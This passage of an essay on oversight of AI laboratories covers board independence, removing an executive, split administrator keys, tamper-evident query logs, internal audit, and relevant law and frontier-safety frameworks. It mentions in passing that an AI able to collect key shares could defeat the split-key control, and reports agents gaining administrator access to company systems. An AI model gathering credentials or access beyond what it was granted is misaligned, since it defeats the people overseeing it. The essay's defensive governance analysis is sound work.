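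A cooling-off period limits the jobs a director can hold before or after serving. The stock exchange considers the previous three years but doesn't restrict what directors do after they leave. The evidence on revolving doors is mixed, but a director who hopes to work for the custodian later may be tempted to treat it leniently. Banning directors from taking jobs, consultancy or grants from the custodian for two years after they leave would weaken the temptation. The custodian would probably have to pay people to accept the ban, and some specialists would still refuse.

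The exchange also requires audit committee members to be able to read accounts. A custodian's charter could likewise require at least two directors who can interpret its technical records. If only one could, the others could not tell whether he was mistaken or too friendly with management. These directors would also need enough time for the work. None of the external ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues examined seems to have required full-time work, and one held only two official meetings a year. The researchers expect few qualified people to be willing to work full-time, so a custodian might do better to pay two specialists to work half of each week and let the other directors attend monthly.

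### Removing an executive and keeping control

Under Delaware's usual rules, a chief executive who sits on the board can vote on his own dismissal. On a board of eight, his colleagues then need five votes, because a four-to-four tie fails. If he could not vote and was not counted in the total, four of the other seven would be enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum requirement can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board could not respond to emergencies if it could hold urgent meetings only at the company's request. Any two directors should therefore be able to call a meeting at a day's notice.

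The rules could make suspension easier than dismissal. The board might let any two members of a three-director committee suspend the chief executive on full pay for 30 days while outside lawyers investigate. Market Basket's directors suspended their chief executive before they dismissed him in 2025, and that dismissal lasted. Two hostile directors could use the committee's power to disrupt the whole organisation, so a majority of the full board should be able to lift the suspension at any time.

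An executive who expects to lose a board vote may try to change the board's membership, as Altman did when he sought Toner's removal from OpenAI's board in 2023. Schuett and colleagues propose that removing an ethics board member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Nobody should be able to remove a member for a decision on the substance of a case. A custodian could add a rule that no director loses her seat while an inquiry into the chief executive is open, unless a court orders it. These protections also keep lazy and mistaken directors in place, so they suit a board with fixed terms better than one whose members can stay indefinitely.

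Directors can also resign in protest, but they then lose their influence over the company. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations drew attention to the plan. Axon later set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products.

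A board also needs someone ready to take over when it dismisses a chief executive. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in three days, and Nvidia had nobody ready. A board could choose a deputy every year and watch her run the organisation for a month while the chief executive is away. It could also ask her privately whether she would take over after a dismissal that most of the staff opposed. The directors should ask more than once, because Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then moved to rehire him. However, an ambitious deputy might start building a case against the chief executive, and disappointed rivals might leave.

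Whoever controls the machines can enforce or block a dismissal. Suppose changing an AI system's passwords requires an administrator's key. Engineers can split that key into five shares so that restoring it requires any three. The chief executive, his deputy, the head of security, the board's own engineer and an outside trustee could each keep one. If the chief executive were dismissed, any three of the other four could lock him out, and he could prevent this only if two of them sided with him. The board's engineer and the trustee could not take over the system without a third share.

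Rules on technical access need to cover the company that supplies the computers. Its contract could state whose instructions it must follow after a dismissal and forbid it from running the system for departing staff. In 2023 Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, offered jobs to OpenAI employees who were threatening to leave.

Split keys slow urgent repairs, and the loss of three shares would lock everyone out. The holders should keep their shares off the network, because an AI that can collect keys could defeat the arrangement without any executive's help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems.

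### Seeing the asset without management's help

Schuett and colleagues point out that a company may withhold or misrepresent facts, deliver them late or bury them in long documents. They advise an ethics board to combine several sources and check important information against more than one. A board of part-time directors can hardly do this without its own staff. The board also needs a budget that management cannot cut during a disagreement. Meta's Oversight Board spends $20 million a year, which Meta pays into a trust several years in advance.

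At an AI laboratory, the board's engineers would most need a log of every question anyone asks the system. Whoever controls an ordinary log can delete entries from it. To prevent this, the system could send each entry to a computer the board controls before answering. It could also attach to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Altering an old entry would then change every later code, so a director who had kept only the latest code could detect the tampering.

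The codes cannot reveal questions that never reached the log. The engineers could look for gaps by sending test questions through every route they know. If a fault kept one question in ten out of the log at random, 30 test questions would expose it with this probability:

*1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%*

But test questions would not expose an executive who hid only his own questions. So the board would also have to know about every copy of the system and every machine that could run it, much as nuclear plant operators account for their fuel.

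The engineers could also test what the system can do, for example by checking whether it refuses to help design a toxic compound. If management ran these tests, the directors would be in the same position as Theranos's board, which read slides about a device its members had never tried.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, stress that technical access improves oversight but increases the risk to secret information. They say a company can limit that risk by giving different reviewers different levels of access, having them read in a secure room, or restricting how long and how fast they can read. The board should run the room, because whoever runs it may be able to watch the readers, as the CIA did with the Senate's investigators.

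Internal audit is an older way to get independent information to directors. An internal team checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the executive in charge of risk tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. Employees could also take complaints about their superiors to the team.

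Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Schuett found no sign that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit team, so its value at those companies was unproven. He also expects such a team to annoy researchers and delay some releases, and few people know both AI and auditing. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors. It would help if the board itself hired, paid and dismissed the head of audit, and if every director received each report on the same day. INPO sent its worst findings about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to the chief executive, who also chaired the board.

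Auditors can examine an AI model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. According to Gomez and colleagues, tests of a model need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the checking of access controls, logs and the protection of the model's files, and their findings stay valid for longer. These access checks probably matter most at a laboratory that uses its AI only internally. Outside reviewers have mostly ignored what developers do with models before release.

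They also see advantages in a mixed team, with a head of audit inside the company and outside specialists for particular jobs, so that the most sensitive material can stay with the insider. But the usual yearly audit would be too slow. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits.

### What law and voluntary agreements require

Delaware law demands much less than this. Under the duty applied in the Blue Bell case, directors only have to "try" to set up a reasonable monitoring system (court quoted in Jones Day, 2019). The case also shows that much can depend on how a shareholder frames the complaint. According to Midpage, the lower court dismissed the complaint because it thought the shareholder was attacking the effectiveness of the company's monitoring, not its existence, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed.

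Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed their main claim to go ahead. The shareholders alleged that none of the board's five standing committees was specifically responsible for overseeing aeroplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but they said it had never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before the aircraft was grounded. A former director had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

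Zurn called the legal standard "extremely difficult" for shareholders to meet but held that they had met it in two ways, by plausibly alleging that the directors had no reporting system for safety and that the directors had ignored a clear warning. The directors later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so the allegations never went to trial. *Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the decision in a series of cases after product-safety disasters in which independent directors faced possible personal liability.

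The threat of liability gives directors a reason to ask about safety, but their duty protects the company and its shareholders. Zurn described the dead and their families as the primary victims, yet the claim belonged to Boeing because the crashes had cost it billions of dollars. If the head of a laboratory secretly used its AI to help someone make a poison and the laboratory lost nothing, its board might never face such a claim.

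California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, helps warnings from staff reach the board. Large developers must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as one. As enacted, the law treats a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a laboratory with no sales could escape these duties.

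The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives boards a more definite role. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers that sign it must decide who will assess whether they are managing large-scale risks adequately, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The assessors may be the developer's own staff or outsiders.

The companies' own frameworks promised little board oversight. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only three received any credit for oversight by a board-level risk committee. One of these, Anthropic's, scored just 25% on that criterion because the company's directors received safety reports but it had no designated risk committee.

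| Developer | Risk committee of the board | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 10% or less | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% or less | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Nvidia | 10% or less | 0% |

OpenAI and Naver scored highest on committees but zero on internal audit. On paper, their directors could overrule management but had no audit team to check management's reports. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it commits to in its framework. The scores are also out of date, since Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee.

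In September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should designate an independent board committee to oversee its controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that this committee receives reports from an internal team and from an outside auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

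This would be a change for Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, whose frameworks had scored 10% or less on board committees. But nobody can enforce the one-page accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Press summaries of the accord do not mention any power for the committee to stop a release or any right to inspect a model itself.

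Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. It is unclear whether these evaluators report to the directors. If the companies count them as the outside evaluators the accord requires, the evaluators' reports should reach the board committee. Managers would also find it harder to soften reports that go straight to directors. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised outside evaluators freedom from such interference.

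### A laboratory with exclusive use of a scientific AI

Take again the laboratory where only the director and a few deputies can query an AI that designs drugs, and suppose that a relative of his is trading on its predictions about other companies' trials. The board has a 0.5 chance of seeing this. If it does, it has a 0.8 chance of judging the evidence correctly. A board that has judged correctly votes to remove him with a probability of 0.5, and the decision then holds with a probability of 0.3. The chance that the whole check works is the product of the four:

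*0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06*

The laboratory could prepare for a handover by naming a deputy, splitting the administrator's key and signing a suitable contract with its computer supplier. It could also give the board its own copy of the query log and an engineer to read it. Suppose the handover plan raises the chance that a removal holds to 0.9, and the log raises the chance that the board sees a problem to 0.9.

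| Reform | See | Judge | Act | Hold | Check works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Log only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Handover plan only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 32% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real laboratory. They show how a series of fairly likely steps can have an unlikely result, and why improving only one step may help little. A board that saw everything, judged perfectly and always voted correctly would still succeed only 30% of the time if its decisions held 30% of the time. Perfect judgement alone would raise the original 6% chance of success to 7.5%. Even with both reforms, the check fails about two times in three, mainly because the directors still have only an even chance of voting to act. Better appointment rules would help most at that step.

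A modest increase in the chance of being stopped can still affect a director's decision to misuse the system. If he cares only about the expected result, the board deters him when that chance multiplied by his loss from being stopped exceeds his gain. The loss must be about 17 times the gain if the chance is 6%, but only about three times the gain if it is 32%.

The reforms probably interact, although the table assumes they are independent. Board members who expect a dismissal to fail may not vote for it, so a handover plan could make them more willing to act. If the plan raised the chance that they act from 0.5 to 0.7, the check would work 45% of the time with both reforms. The director could also adapt by copying the system to a machine without a log, which would make him harder to catch.

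With all these rules in place, the board's engineer might notice that a series of questions about rival companies' drugs matched no research project. She would tell every board member that day. A committee would suspend the laboratory's director, and three of the key holders would lock him out of the system that evening. The deputy would take over and tell the staff that their jobs and projects were safe. Outside lawyers would then have 30 days to question witnesses, including the suspended director, before the full board voted.

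### Who checks the board

The engineer may have misread the log, or the director may have been checking whether the laboratory should buy one of those drugs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that serious misuse occurs in five out of every 100 years of a laboratory's operation. The board notices 90% of it, and in 10% of the other years it suspects an innocent director. It would then have 4.5 correct suspicions and 9.5 false ones, so about two in three would be wrong. Where serious misuse is rare, even a fairly accurate board will often suspect the wrong person. It should therefore suspend and investigate before it dismisses anyone, and let the accused answer. According to WilmerHale, OpenAI's directors did neither in 2023.

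An inquiry can establish who asked a question, but not whether a promising project is worth its risks. A cautious board might block research that would have saved many lives, and no voting rule can prevent this. It might help if a halt expired after 90 days unless the board renewed it with written reasons. The directors would then have to re-examine the evidence, and the researchers would know which objection to answer.

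Giving the board access also makes leaks more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among ten people is 9.6%. Adding three engineers for the board raises this to 12.2%. The laboratory can reduce the added risk by letting the engineer who reads the log see the questions but not the most dangerous answers, and by giving her no way to copy the system. The remaining risk seems worth accepting if the alternative is that only the director and his deputies know what they ask the system.

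The most serious objection is that a board with its own engineers, the power to dismiss the director and a share of the keys might seize the asset for itself. Board members can be as greedy or as sure of their own judgement as executives, and a board that has just dismissed the director faces little resistance. The safest rule is to let the board inspect and stop the system but never use it for its own purposes. Its engineers' tests would go into the same log as everyone else's questions, and board members would have no accounts on the system. Restarting the system after a halt would require key shares from both management and the board's side.

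Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful ethics board would need oversight too, and mention a central body that could oversee several of them. But somebody would then have to oversee the central body, which would know even less about each company. More overseers also slow the board in an emergency. A custodian could instead give an outside body, such as a trust or an attorney general, a few narrow powers over the board. The outside body would receive a copy of the log and notice of every suspension, and could ask a court to remove directors who broke the rules. It would not need to know much about drug design, because it would only have to notice that the board had used a system the board was forbidden to use.
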